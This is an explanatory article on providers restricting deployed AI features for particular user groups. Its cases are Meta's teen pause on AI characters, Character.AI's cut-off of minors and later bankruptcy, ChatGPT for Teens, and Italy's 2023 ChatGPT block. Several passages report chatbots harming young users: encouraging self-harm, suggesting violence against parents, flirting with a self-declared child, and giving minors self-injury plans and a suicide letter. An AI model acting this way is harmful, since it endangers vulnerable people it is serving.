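# Restricting a deployed AI feature for one group of users as a safety measure

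## What does it mean to restrict an AI feature for one group of users?

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with names and personas that people talk to for company or role-play. Teenagers would keep Meta's general assistant, which answers questions and helps with schoolwork, and adults would keep both. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), a post by two Meta executives that the company updated with the news, described the change as a temporary pause while Meta built a new version of the characters.

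Meta's pause was a segment restriction, because it switched off a launched feature for one group of users while others kept it. Meta did not repair the existing characters or take them off the market, and adults could keep talking to them as before. Meta restricted access by age, while other providers have done so by country, app or subscription.

### The responses open to a provider

A provider that finds a launched feature doing harm has five main responses, and it can use several at once:

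- A patch changes the model, its instructions or its filters to remove the harmful behaviour for everyone.
- A rollback replaces a faulty model version with an earlier one.
- A segment restriction switches off or narrows the feature for one group of users while others keep it.
- A feature withdrawal switches the feature off for all users while the rest of the product stays available.
- A full recall takes the whole model or service away from all users.

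Meta's removal of an image-generation option in the same year is an example of feature withdrawal. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its assistant. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that one option let a user tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. Three days later Meta (2026) conceded that the option had "missed the mark" and removed it for everyone, but kept the rest of Muse Image.

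Patches, rollbacks, withdrawals and recalls apply to every user, so the provider doesn't need to know who is using the product. A segment restriction that blocks a fourteen-year-old but not her teacher works only as well as the provider can tell the two apart. But it lets the teacher keep a feature that may be doing her no harm, and it lets the provider act before it knows how to fix the model.

### The O'Brien taxonomy

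O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) began the systematic study of these options in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model is already in use, so they borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Their toolkit, which draws heavily on an earlier list by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, has five categories.

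| Category in O'Brien and colleagues | What the developer does | Nearest response in the list above |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only approved ones | Segment restriction |
| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, calls, users or applications | None: use continues at a lower volume |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters outputs, shortens the model's working memory, stops users retraining it, tries to remove dangerous abilities | Patch or feature withdrawal |
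| Use-case restrictions | Forbids high-stakes applications, narrows the model to one task, limits the tools it can operate | None exactly: the line runs between purposes |
| Shutdown | Pulls the model from the market, cuts its power, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Full recall |

Rollback has no row of its own and comes up only under shutdown, where O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may have to pull older versions too if it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. They also note that one kind of patch, training a model on human ratings of its answers, can steer it away from dangerous output but does not directly remove its ability to produce such output.

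Real cases seldom fit one category. Meta's pause combined a user-based restriction (teenagers) with a feature restriction (the characters). A user-based restriction alone would have shut teenagers out of Meta's AI altogether, and a feature restriction alone would have taken the characters from adults as well. O'Brien and colleagues expected such combinations and described the categories as a toolbox. In one of their examples, a laboratory lets outside auditors retrain a model and use it at full generality, while everyone else gets the model without those two privileges.

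A company can also narrow a feature for one group without removing it. Teenagers kept access to Meta's assistant, but in a more restricted form than adults have. In *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), Meta said it aims to avoid answers that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over, and warned that the assistant may refuse some questions. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can tighten this further with a "Limited Content" setting in the separate Meta AI app. Meta's teenage users therefore face two restrictions of different strength, one on the characters and one on the assistant.

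O'Brien and colleagues had catastrophes in mind, such as AI-assisted pandemics, but their reason for wanting partial measures also applies to a teenager's chatbot, where the stakes are much lower. Once people and businesses depend on a model, a shutdown hurts them, so the developer becomes slower to order one. A narrower restriction disrupts less, which makes it easier to order. Microsoft and Meta each shut down a model before much depended on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

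### Why the provider has to host the model

Meta could impose its pause because the characters run on computers it controls. Each message sent to a character on Instagram reaches those computers along with the identity of the sender's account. Meta can check the account before the model runs and refuse the request if the account belongs to an excluded group. Users do not have to install anything, and a simple block like this can take effect within hours.

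That concerns only the engineering, and companies may take longer for other reasons. Meta announced that its teen pause would begin "in the coming weeks", but it had already removed the Instagram tagging option when it announced that change.

These restrictions don't work for a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model without contacting the developer. Requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't check them. The developer can delete the download page but not the copies people already have, and users can keep running an old version after a patched one is released. O'Brien and colleagues left open models such as BLOOM and Llama-2 out of their scheme for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. This limit applies to all five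 responses, including full recall. It can also weaken restrictions on hosted products, because a user shut out of one may be able to download a substitute.

A provider has less control over who uses its hosted model when people use it through another company's app. A business can build its own chatbot on the model through a developer interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider then sees the business's account but often knows little about the person typing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these second-order users are harder to identify than paying customers, and that reaching them may require identity checks and data-sharing between the companies. A provider may therefore be able to cut off an entire app easily but have no way to cut off only the minors who use it.

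### The four parts of a restriction

A full description of a segment restriction covers who is excluded, how the provider recognises them, which surfaces the block applies to, and what would end it. A surface is a place where users reach a feature, such as a website, a phone app, a reply bot or a developer interface. For example, "teenagers can no longer use AI characters" is an incomplete description of Meta's pause because it leaves out the last three elements.

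Meta excluded teenagers in every country from its AI characters at once. Its announcement included no exemption for parents who were content with the characters. In October 2025, the company had promised to let parents decide whether to turn the characters off or block particular ones.

Meta excluded anyone who had given it a teenager's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom its age prediction technology marked as probable teenagers. (Age prediction means estimating from an account's behaviour and data whether its user is a minor.) This is what O'Brien and colleagues call a blocklist, a list of users to refuse. Anyone not on the list keeps access by default, including a teenager who typed a false birth date and whom the software fails to flag. An allowlist, a list of approved users who keep access when others lose it, would reverse the default, so every unknown person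 would lose the characters until they had shown that they were adults. The rule would still be meant to exclude only teenagers, but its mistakes would shut out adults who had not yet proved their age.

Mosseri and Wang wrote that the pause would apply "across our apps". Meta offers its AI inside several social and messaging apps and also as a separate app. A company has to cover each of these, and may not cover them all at once. In April 2026, for example, Meta began showing supervising parents the topics their children had raised with the assistant on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Parents got the same view of the Meta AI app only in October, as Hutchinson reported. For about half a year, a teenager could move a conversation out of a parent's view by opening the Meta AI app instead. A block on a feature would have the same gap if the provider rolled it out one app at a time.

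The ending condition is the weakest part of Meta's design. The pause would last "until the updated experience is ready", with no date and no published test of readiness, and a restriction on such terms can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, relayed a report that the new characters would give age-appropriate answers and keep to topics like education, sport and hobbies. But Mosseri and Wang had described the old characters available to teenagers in almost the same words in October 2025. The clearest promised difference was that parental controls would apply to the new version. An outsider cannot tell from this how the new characters' conversations would have to improve, or who would judge whether they had.

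### Harm to the user and harm by the user

A provider may exclude a group of users to protect them or to stop them from doing harm. Meta's pause protects the people it excludes. While teenagers could still use Meta's AI companions, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, had judged the companions unsafe for anyone under 18. It reported that they misled teenagers by claiming to be real and readily promoted self-harm and eating disorders.

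The danger of Meta's Muse Image option was that users could harm the people pictured while running little risk themselves. Those people might never have opened Meta's assistant, but the option was on by default, so they had to opt out. SAG-AFTRA, the union of American actors and other media professionals, told its members to do so. After Meta withdrew the option, a union spokesperson called nonconsensual digital replicas a well-known danger, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

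A restriction that some people get around is much better at preventing harm to users than harm that users do to others. Suppose a block stops nine in ten of the people it is meant to stop. If they are minors whom a chatbot harms, the block prevents roughly nine-tenths of that harm, at least on that service. This assumes that the children who get through are no more vulnerable than the rest, which may be false, since those most attached to the chatbot have the most reason to try to get around the block. If they are people who want to make abusive images of others, the remaining tenth can each make as many images as the service allows, including for the people who were blocked, so the number of victims might hardly fall.

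A restriction meant to prevent abuse also has to cover a group that contains most of the would-be abusers and few other people. Such a group is much harder to identify than the people vulnerable to a companion chatbot, for whom age is a crude but sensible marker. O'Brien and colleagues describe blocklists as a response to "anticipated or historical misuse", and past misuse at least identifies particular accounts, whereas a person's country or price plan is very weak evidence of their intentions. With Muse Image, Meta had instead tried to protect possible victims by excluding some accounts as subjects and letting other people opt out. When critics rejected that approach, no obvious group of users remained to exclude, and Meta withdrew the option from everyone.

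The same person can be involved in both harms, as when a fifteen-year-old makes a sexual image of a classmate. An age limit would protect the classmate only from other minors on the service.

Even if a provider restricts the right group of users, it may switch off too little. Common Sense Media said Meta's safety systems failed vulnerable teenagers in every mode of use, which would include the ordinary assistant that teenagers kept when Meta paused their access to its AI companions in January 2026. If that criticism was right, the pause removed the most obvious source of harm but left another in place. Meta has since described further protections for the assistant.

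### Features that a group never had

Excluding a group from a feature at launch is not a segment restriction, because the group never had the feature. For example, Meta kept under-18s and private accounts out of the Muse Image option from its first day, according to a company spokesperson's account in FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used in AI* (2026). A restriction after launch takes away something that people have built habits around and, with companion chatbots, perhaps become attached to. It also leaves more evidence, since one can compare what the group did before and after. If the group never had the feature, this comparison is impossible, and any estimate of the harm avoided has to come from other users or other products.

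What a restriction covers can change over time. Meta stopped teenagers' access to its existing AI characters and promised them a new version. If Meta released that version only to adults, teenagers would have neither the characters they lost nor the new version.

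## What happened when Character.AI and Meta cut off minors?

Character.AI, a smaller company than Meta, imposed a similar restriction two months before Meta announced its pause. It runs a companion chatbot service on which people write their own characters and talk to them. Anyone aged 13 or over could do so until November 2025, when the company ended those conversations for users under 18 and kept them for adults. Its case has a longer history than Meta's because it had already tried a milder restriction on the same users, and a year later it went bankrupt and put the service up for sale.

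### Character.AI's teen version

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, ties his death to a breakdown that followed a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

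Two Texas families also sued Character.AI, over children aged 11 and 17 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). They alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The company agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in early 2026 (Egypt Independent, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*), so no jury weighed the evidence in those five.

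By autumn 2025 teenagers had their own version of the service. Dataconomy (2025) listed its safeguards: a filtered set of characters, limits on romantic dialogue, notices of time spent on the platform, and a tool that let parents monitor a child's use. These safeguards already restricted the feature for one group of users, but didn't remove it. Dataconomy also reported that use by under-18s had fallen noticeably. That alone doesn't show that anyone was safer, since some teenagers may have found the filtered characters dull and others may have given a false age.

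Filtering is hard on a service where users write the characters, because they keep adding new ones. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, summarised a series of investigations by the magazine Futurism into what minors could access. Its reporters found chatbots devoted to suicide, self-harm and coaching in eating disorders, along with simulations of school shootings. If minors could open these characters, the filter was failing to block the content it was meant to block.

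A second test, which Nolan described, is weaker evidence about the teen version. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it that she was a child. However, a user's account determined which version they got, so telling the character her age would not have given the reporter the teen version. The test does show that the character responded improperly to a user who said she was underage, which matters for every teenager registered as an adult. Character.AI later removed the character.

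### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having "open-ended" chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company said it would lower over the following weeks. It also announced software for estimating users' ages. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the company would move any user whom the software marked as a minor into the existing teen version before applying the new restriction.

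Character.AI cut off minors roughly on schedule. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* says the cut-off began on 24 November in the United States, with other countries following. Silberling (2025), in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, wrote on 25 November that under-18s could no longer use the chatbots as of that week. Teenagers had less than four weeks' notice.

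Minors on Character.AI could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, and the company promised them other things to do with the characters, such as making videos and streams. The main replacement was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format in which a teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. This structure leaves much less room than a chat for confiding in a character or carrying on a romance with one. According to YPulse, the company said Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats.

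In BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, stressed that the company was not closing the app to under-18s and said he hoped they would move to AI games, short videos and storytelling. He called this a "big bet". Wanting to keep these users gave the company a commercial reason to restrict only open-ended chat, the feature it considered risky.

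Over thirteen months, Character.AI restricted what its characters could say to minors, then limited how long minors could talk to them, and finally stopped minors from talking to them at all. The company may have learned that the filters were not enough, and its announcement partly supports this explanation. Futurism's *Scratch That* quotes the company as citing questions from regulators and in the news about the content teenagers may meet, and about how open-ended chat might affect them even when content controls work perfectly. If that second worry is correct, a better filter would not have solved the problem, because a character could avoid every forbidden subject and still become the main relationship in a lonely fourteen-year-old's life.

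The other explanation is that keeping teenagers had become too great a legal risk. The company introduced its first measures around the time of the first lawsuit. By the time of the ban, it faced several more suits, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. That same week, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Futurism noted that the company's post didn't mention the lawsuits. Both explanations could be true, and the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered. Data on how teenagers fared under the filtered version would help, but the company based its stated reasons on outsiders' questions instead.

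### Praise and doubts

Some of the warmest praise came from Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents several of the families suing Character.AI. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way. He still expected chatbot developers to answer for past harm. Garcia was more critical and called the age checks meaningless unless the company explained how they would work.

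Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and represents other plaintiffs, thought the ban was at best an incomplete remedy. She called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the characters. She also complained that the company had said nothing about the psychological effect of cutting off young people who were already attached. She told Bloomberg Law that the product should have had an age limit at launch, and that the ban did not change the company's incentives to design it differently.

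Her argument is strongest against the company's own reasoning. If open-ended chat can harm a teenager even with perfect filters, the form of the product causes the harm, which would probably not stop when the user turns 18. A defender could reply that adults are less vulnerable on average and are entitled to take risks that a company shouldn't offer a child. That justifies treating the two groups differently, but it doesn't show that the adult version is safe. Jain expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern adults.

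Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, defended the ban as self-regulation, comparing it to the film and video-game industries' own age ratings. The comparison is a little generous to Character.AI, because films are rated before release, while the company had offered its chatbots to teenagers for years before deciding that they were unsuitable. According to YPulse, safety advocates made a similar point about Stories, calling it an admission that the products had been "inherently unsafe for young users from the beginning". Farley also said that the ban would probably not end the existing lawsuits, and it brought the company no quick legal relief. The settlements came later, and state officials continued to press their own claims.

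### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the cut-off, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. None of the published explanations links the bankruptcy to the company's decision to restrict a large part of its audience.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that lists high costs, possible liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement". A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent mentioned the ban as one of several safety changes but did not list it among the causes. "Regulatory" could be stretched to include the cost of restricting minors, but the company did not say it meant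 this.

Character.AI's finances also appear to have been in trouble before the ban, which took effect only in the last weeks of 2025. According to figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which Bot Mutiny took from the news site 404 Media, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Computing alone cost at least about twice what the company earned in its best month. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal bills.

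Losing teenagers' chats may have reduced Character.AI's income, its computing costs or both. The reported figures do not separate minors from adults, so they don't show which happened or how much the age restriction cost the company. By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement and credited to cheaper hardware, staff cuts and a switch to other developers' open-weight models.

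The restriction on minors affected the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the court two days after the filing that any buyer would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. In November, 42 of them moved to block the sale of the accounts and chat logs. They counted more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, objected that children and families had never imagined anyone could auction their most personal thoughts.

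*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, named the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier. The firm bid more than $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models. The sale would include adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of under-18s or the data attached to them. Harrison Dupré, writing the same day, still described minors' chat logs as part of what was for sale, which conflicts with the company's more specific account of the terms. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

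If the deal closes on those terms, it will take away more than the November 2025 ban did. Teenagers kept their old conversations after the ban, but the new owner would not receive them. The statement does not cover what will happen to the accounts left behind, or whether a minor could open a new one. It is also unclear how the company will decide which accounts to leave out. If it uses the ages in its own records, it will transfer the chats of a fifteen-year-old recorded as an adult to the buyer.

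### Meta's pause

Meta also narrowed the feature before removing it. In October 2025, teenagers on its apps could talk only to a limited group of AI characters. Parents could see whether their children were using the characters and could limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta planned to introduce the new parental controls it had promised on Instagram in early 2026, starting in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

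Meta had not yet released the controls when it announced the pause on 23 January 2026, as Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* noted. It had promised to let parents choose, but the pause made the choice for them. The pause also reached further than the first stage of the controls would have. It covered declared and suspected teenagers worldwide, including in countries such as Brazil, where families would have had to wait for the controls.

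Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* that the company had begun work on new characters for adults and teenagers, and did not want to build the parental controls twice. This stated reason had nothing to do with danger. It is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the pause, because Meta could have avoided the double work by leaving the old characters available to teenagers until the new ones were ready, as it did for adults. Something else must have made another few months of teenage access unattractive, whether concern for the teenagers or for the company.

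Meta was already under pressure when it paused teens' access to its AI characters. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, Reuters had reported on an internal Meta policy document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with underage users. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had since removed them. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that Meta disclosed the pause quietly, on a Friday, in an update to an old blog post, days before a New Mexico trial over allegations that it had put children at risk of sexual exploitation on its platform. The timing is suggestive but proves little about motive, because Meta faced so much scrutiny over its treatment of children that almost any date would have fallen near a trial or hearing.

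Meta had tied the end of the pause to the new characters and set no date. The pause, announced as temporary, apparently lasted at least six months. As of July 2026, Meta's post announcing it carried no notice that the characters had returned, although the company had updated the post in April to clarify how its teen settings relate to film ratings. This is only indirect evidence, since Meta might have reopened the characters without updating the post. It might also have reopened them later in the year.

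### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT, a general assistant that teenagers use for schoolwork and personal questions, and in some cases for company. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. They can still have open-ended conversations, but the chatbot behaves differently in them. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) gives its main features:

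- OpenAI restricts content about suicide and self-harm and blocks romantic and sexual chats.
- The chatbot may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, or imply that it is conscious or has emotions.
- With homework, it is meant to guide students towards an answer and not simply supply one.
- Users who identify themselves as minors, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be minors, go into the teen version automatically.
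- If parent and teenager both opt in, the parent can set "quiet hours" without ChatGPT and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts related to eating disorders.

The rule about feelings targets attachment directly. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team had looked for cues from the model that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. Jain had asked Character.AI for a similar change to the features that foster dependence, though OpenAI made its change for one age group. Character.AI's filters had dealt with subjects such as sex. OpenAI's rule also covers an innocent-sounding remark such as "I missed you", which a filter for sexual content would let through.

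Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company aimed to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material. She also wanted the version to be safe for teenagers whose parents never turn on the controls. That standard is sensible because the controls require the teenager's consent, and the children in most trouble may be the least likely to give it.

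The company had also been under pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning it and six others, and families had sued it over teenagers' mental health crises and suicides. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT for help with dangerous things. The chatbot usually warned them at first, but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It would also write a suicide letter to a child's parents on request.

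These results point to the main risk in OpenAI's design. When Character.AI or Meta correctly identifies a user as a minor and refuses the chat, it doesn't matter how the characters would have behaved. OpenAI has to identify the minor and then rely on its model to follow the teen rules throughout every conversation, including long ones and those where the user tries to get round the rules. The chatbot in the watchdog's test gave a warning but provided the plans anyway. Repeating that test on accounts in the teen version would be a fair way to check whether the model follows the new rules.

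OpenAI's version avoids some of the drawbacks of removal. Teenagers can still get help with algebra, and if one mentions wanting to die, the service can alert a parent, provided the family has linked its accounts. Character.AI and Meta had less to lose by cutting minors off completely, because the features they removed existed mainly for entertainment and companionship. Meta made the same distinction within its own products when it removed the characters but kept a restricted assistant.

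The three companies also differ in what would restore a teenager's access. OpenAI's restriction ends for each person at 18, when the account moves to the adult version. OpenAI warns on a help page that an account can be moved by mistake, and that only the teenager, not a parent, can complete the age check to correct this. Meta's pause ends when Meta decides its new characters are ready. Character.AI named no improvement that would restore open-ended chat for minors, and it is hard to think of one that would, because the company has said it worries that such chat might harm them even with perfect filters.

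## What happened when AI services were restricted in one country?

Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI had to work out which of their users were minors. A provider that restricts a service by country has better information to work with, because every request includes a network address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. A geoblock uses signals like these to refuse people who appear to be in a given place. The best-documented example is Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023.

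### How a geoblock works

In the simplest version, the provider checks only the user's network address. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this check by relaying the user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the provider sees only that computer's address. The provider can also check other signals, but each has gaps.

| Signal | Who gets through | Who loses access by mistake |
|---|---|---|
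| Network address | VPN users, and some visitors whose phones connect through their home network | People abroad whose employer routes their traffic through the blocked country |
| Country on the account | People who gave another country, or who moved in after signing up | People who have since moved away |
| Payment details | Everyone on a free plan, and anyone with a foreign card | Emigrants who kept their old bank |
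| App store region | People who use the website, already have the app, or set their store account to another country | Emigrants who kept their old store account |

Whether a user is wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed depends on whom the rule covers. A German tourist in Rome should lose access if the rule covers everyone in Italy, but keep it if the rule covers only people who live there. A provider can also choose how to combine the signals. Refusing anyone with even one Italian signal blocks more people who are hiding their location, but also more Italians who have left the country.

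OpenAI seems to have blocked users in Italy mainly by network address. Kowatek's *OpenAI geoblocks ChatGPT in Italy* described a simple geoblock that a VPN could get round, but warned that accounts registered in Italy might stay locked anyway. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that ChatGPT worked perfectly through a VPN set to Los Angeles. Another, an Italian living abroad, had lost a paid subscription and received a refund, and blamed the Italian credit card used to pay for it. These are only two reports, but they would make sense if OpenAI used addresses to block visitors and card details to decide whom to refund.

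The app store matters more for services that people mostly use on their phones. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), limited how two Chinese companies could process Italian users' data through DeepSeek, a chatbot that had been downloaded millions of times within days. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores shortly before the order. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but doesn't by itself disable the copies already on people's phones or close the website.

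OpenAI closed the whole ChatGPT site to Italian users. A provider can also geoblock only one function, as xAI later did with some image editing in its chatbot Grok.

### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order.

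According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, the authority complained that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It also complained that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI had no way of checking ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. The authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT until the investigation was complete.

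A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban, but the authority did not block the site. ChatGPT stayed available in Italy for most of 31 March, the day the order became public. That evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would withdraw it (Casilli, 2023, *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*). According to Telangana Today, OpenAI refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in March and paused renewals.

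Liguori and Foco report that the limit applied from the moment OpenAI received the order, and that OpenAI had 20 days to tell the authority what it had done about the complaints. Fortune (2023) reported less precisely that OpenAI had 20 days to comply, which makes the same-day block look like more than the authority had asked for.

The block did not cover every way to use OpenAI's technology. Users on OpenAI's forum reported that the developer interface still worked in Italy, as did Microsoft's Bing, which had a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. One user complained that OpenAI had closed only the free and comparatively safe version.

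The geoblock also dealt with only some of the authority's complaints. It kept Italian children without a VPN off the site and stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations in Italy. But the complaints about training and accuracy concerned anyone whose data OpenAI had gathered from the internet, including people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had already trained the model on their data, and someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about an Italian and get a false answer. The geoblock could help these people mainly by putting pressure on OpenAI to change its practices.

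### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI responded quickly to the pressure, writing to the authority on 3 April, and its managers met the commissioners by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then listed nine measures, and the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI carried out seven of them by 30 April. The Italian block therefore had a published ending condition that an outsider could check, unlike Meta's pause for teenagers.

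OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day, as Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, reported. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records the changes:

- OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages.
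- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion.
- It let users opt out of having their conversations used for training.
- It named "legitimate interest", one of the grounds that European privacy law allows, as its legal basis for training.
- It asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had consented. Existing users had to declare that they were over 13 and, if under 18, that they had a parent's consent.

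None of these changes altered how the model answered questions. The authority had asked for a way to correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, to erase the data. OpenAI said it was still researching correction and offered an email address and the deletion form in the meantime. The age check was also weak, because a child could pass it by lying. That may have been enough for the authority at this stage, since it had asked only for a check based on users' declared age and had set a later deadline for something stricter.

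Some of the changes reached people outside Italy. The authority had required the objection and data deletion tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI offered them to users across Europe. Users in Spain, for example, got these tools without ever having lost access to the service.

The two measures that OpenAI could complete after ChatGPT returned went less smoothly. OpenAI was supposed to agree on a public information campaign with the authority. Instead, it bought newspaper space and pointed to an interview its chief technology officer had given to La Repubblica, and the authority objected that nobody had consulted it. For stricter age checks, OpenAI chose the verification company Yoti in September 2023, with options ranging from an identity document to an age estimate based on a selfie. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for five months, and the authority no longer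 had the block as leverage.

### The fine and the annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It held that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, informed people poorly, lacked age checks and failed to run an earlier information campaign it was required to run.

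OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Italian authority was no longer the right body to make it. When a company's only European base is in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed, ruling that the authority had lawfully opened the penalty proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed them to Ireland once the base existed.

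Commentators at first read the ruling more broadly. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the court's full reasons were available, said it overturned the substance of the authority's decision. After the reasons became available in May, PPC Land (2026), drawing on an analysis by legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, pointed out that the court had not examined whether OpenAI broke privacy law. The court also did not rule on the emergency order of March 2023. OpenAI had no European base when the authority made that order, so the argument that defeated the fine would not have applied to it. Three years after the block, no court had decided whether the complaints that led to it were right.

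### How the block affected programmers

Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University used the sudden block to study what happens when people lose an AI tool. They did two studies with public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Both studies used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, the difference between their changes is its effect.

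Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian users with 6,407 in Austria and France. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by about 1.0 point in Italy. The 1.2-point difference is half the average rate of 2.4%.

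The estimate implies only about two dozen missing releases over two days among the roughly 960 Italian users who listed an organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change in this group, and users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure. A release postponed from Monday to Thursday would also count as lost output at first, even though the work still got done.

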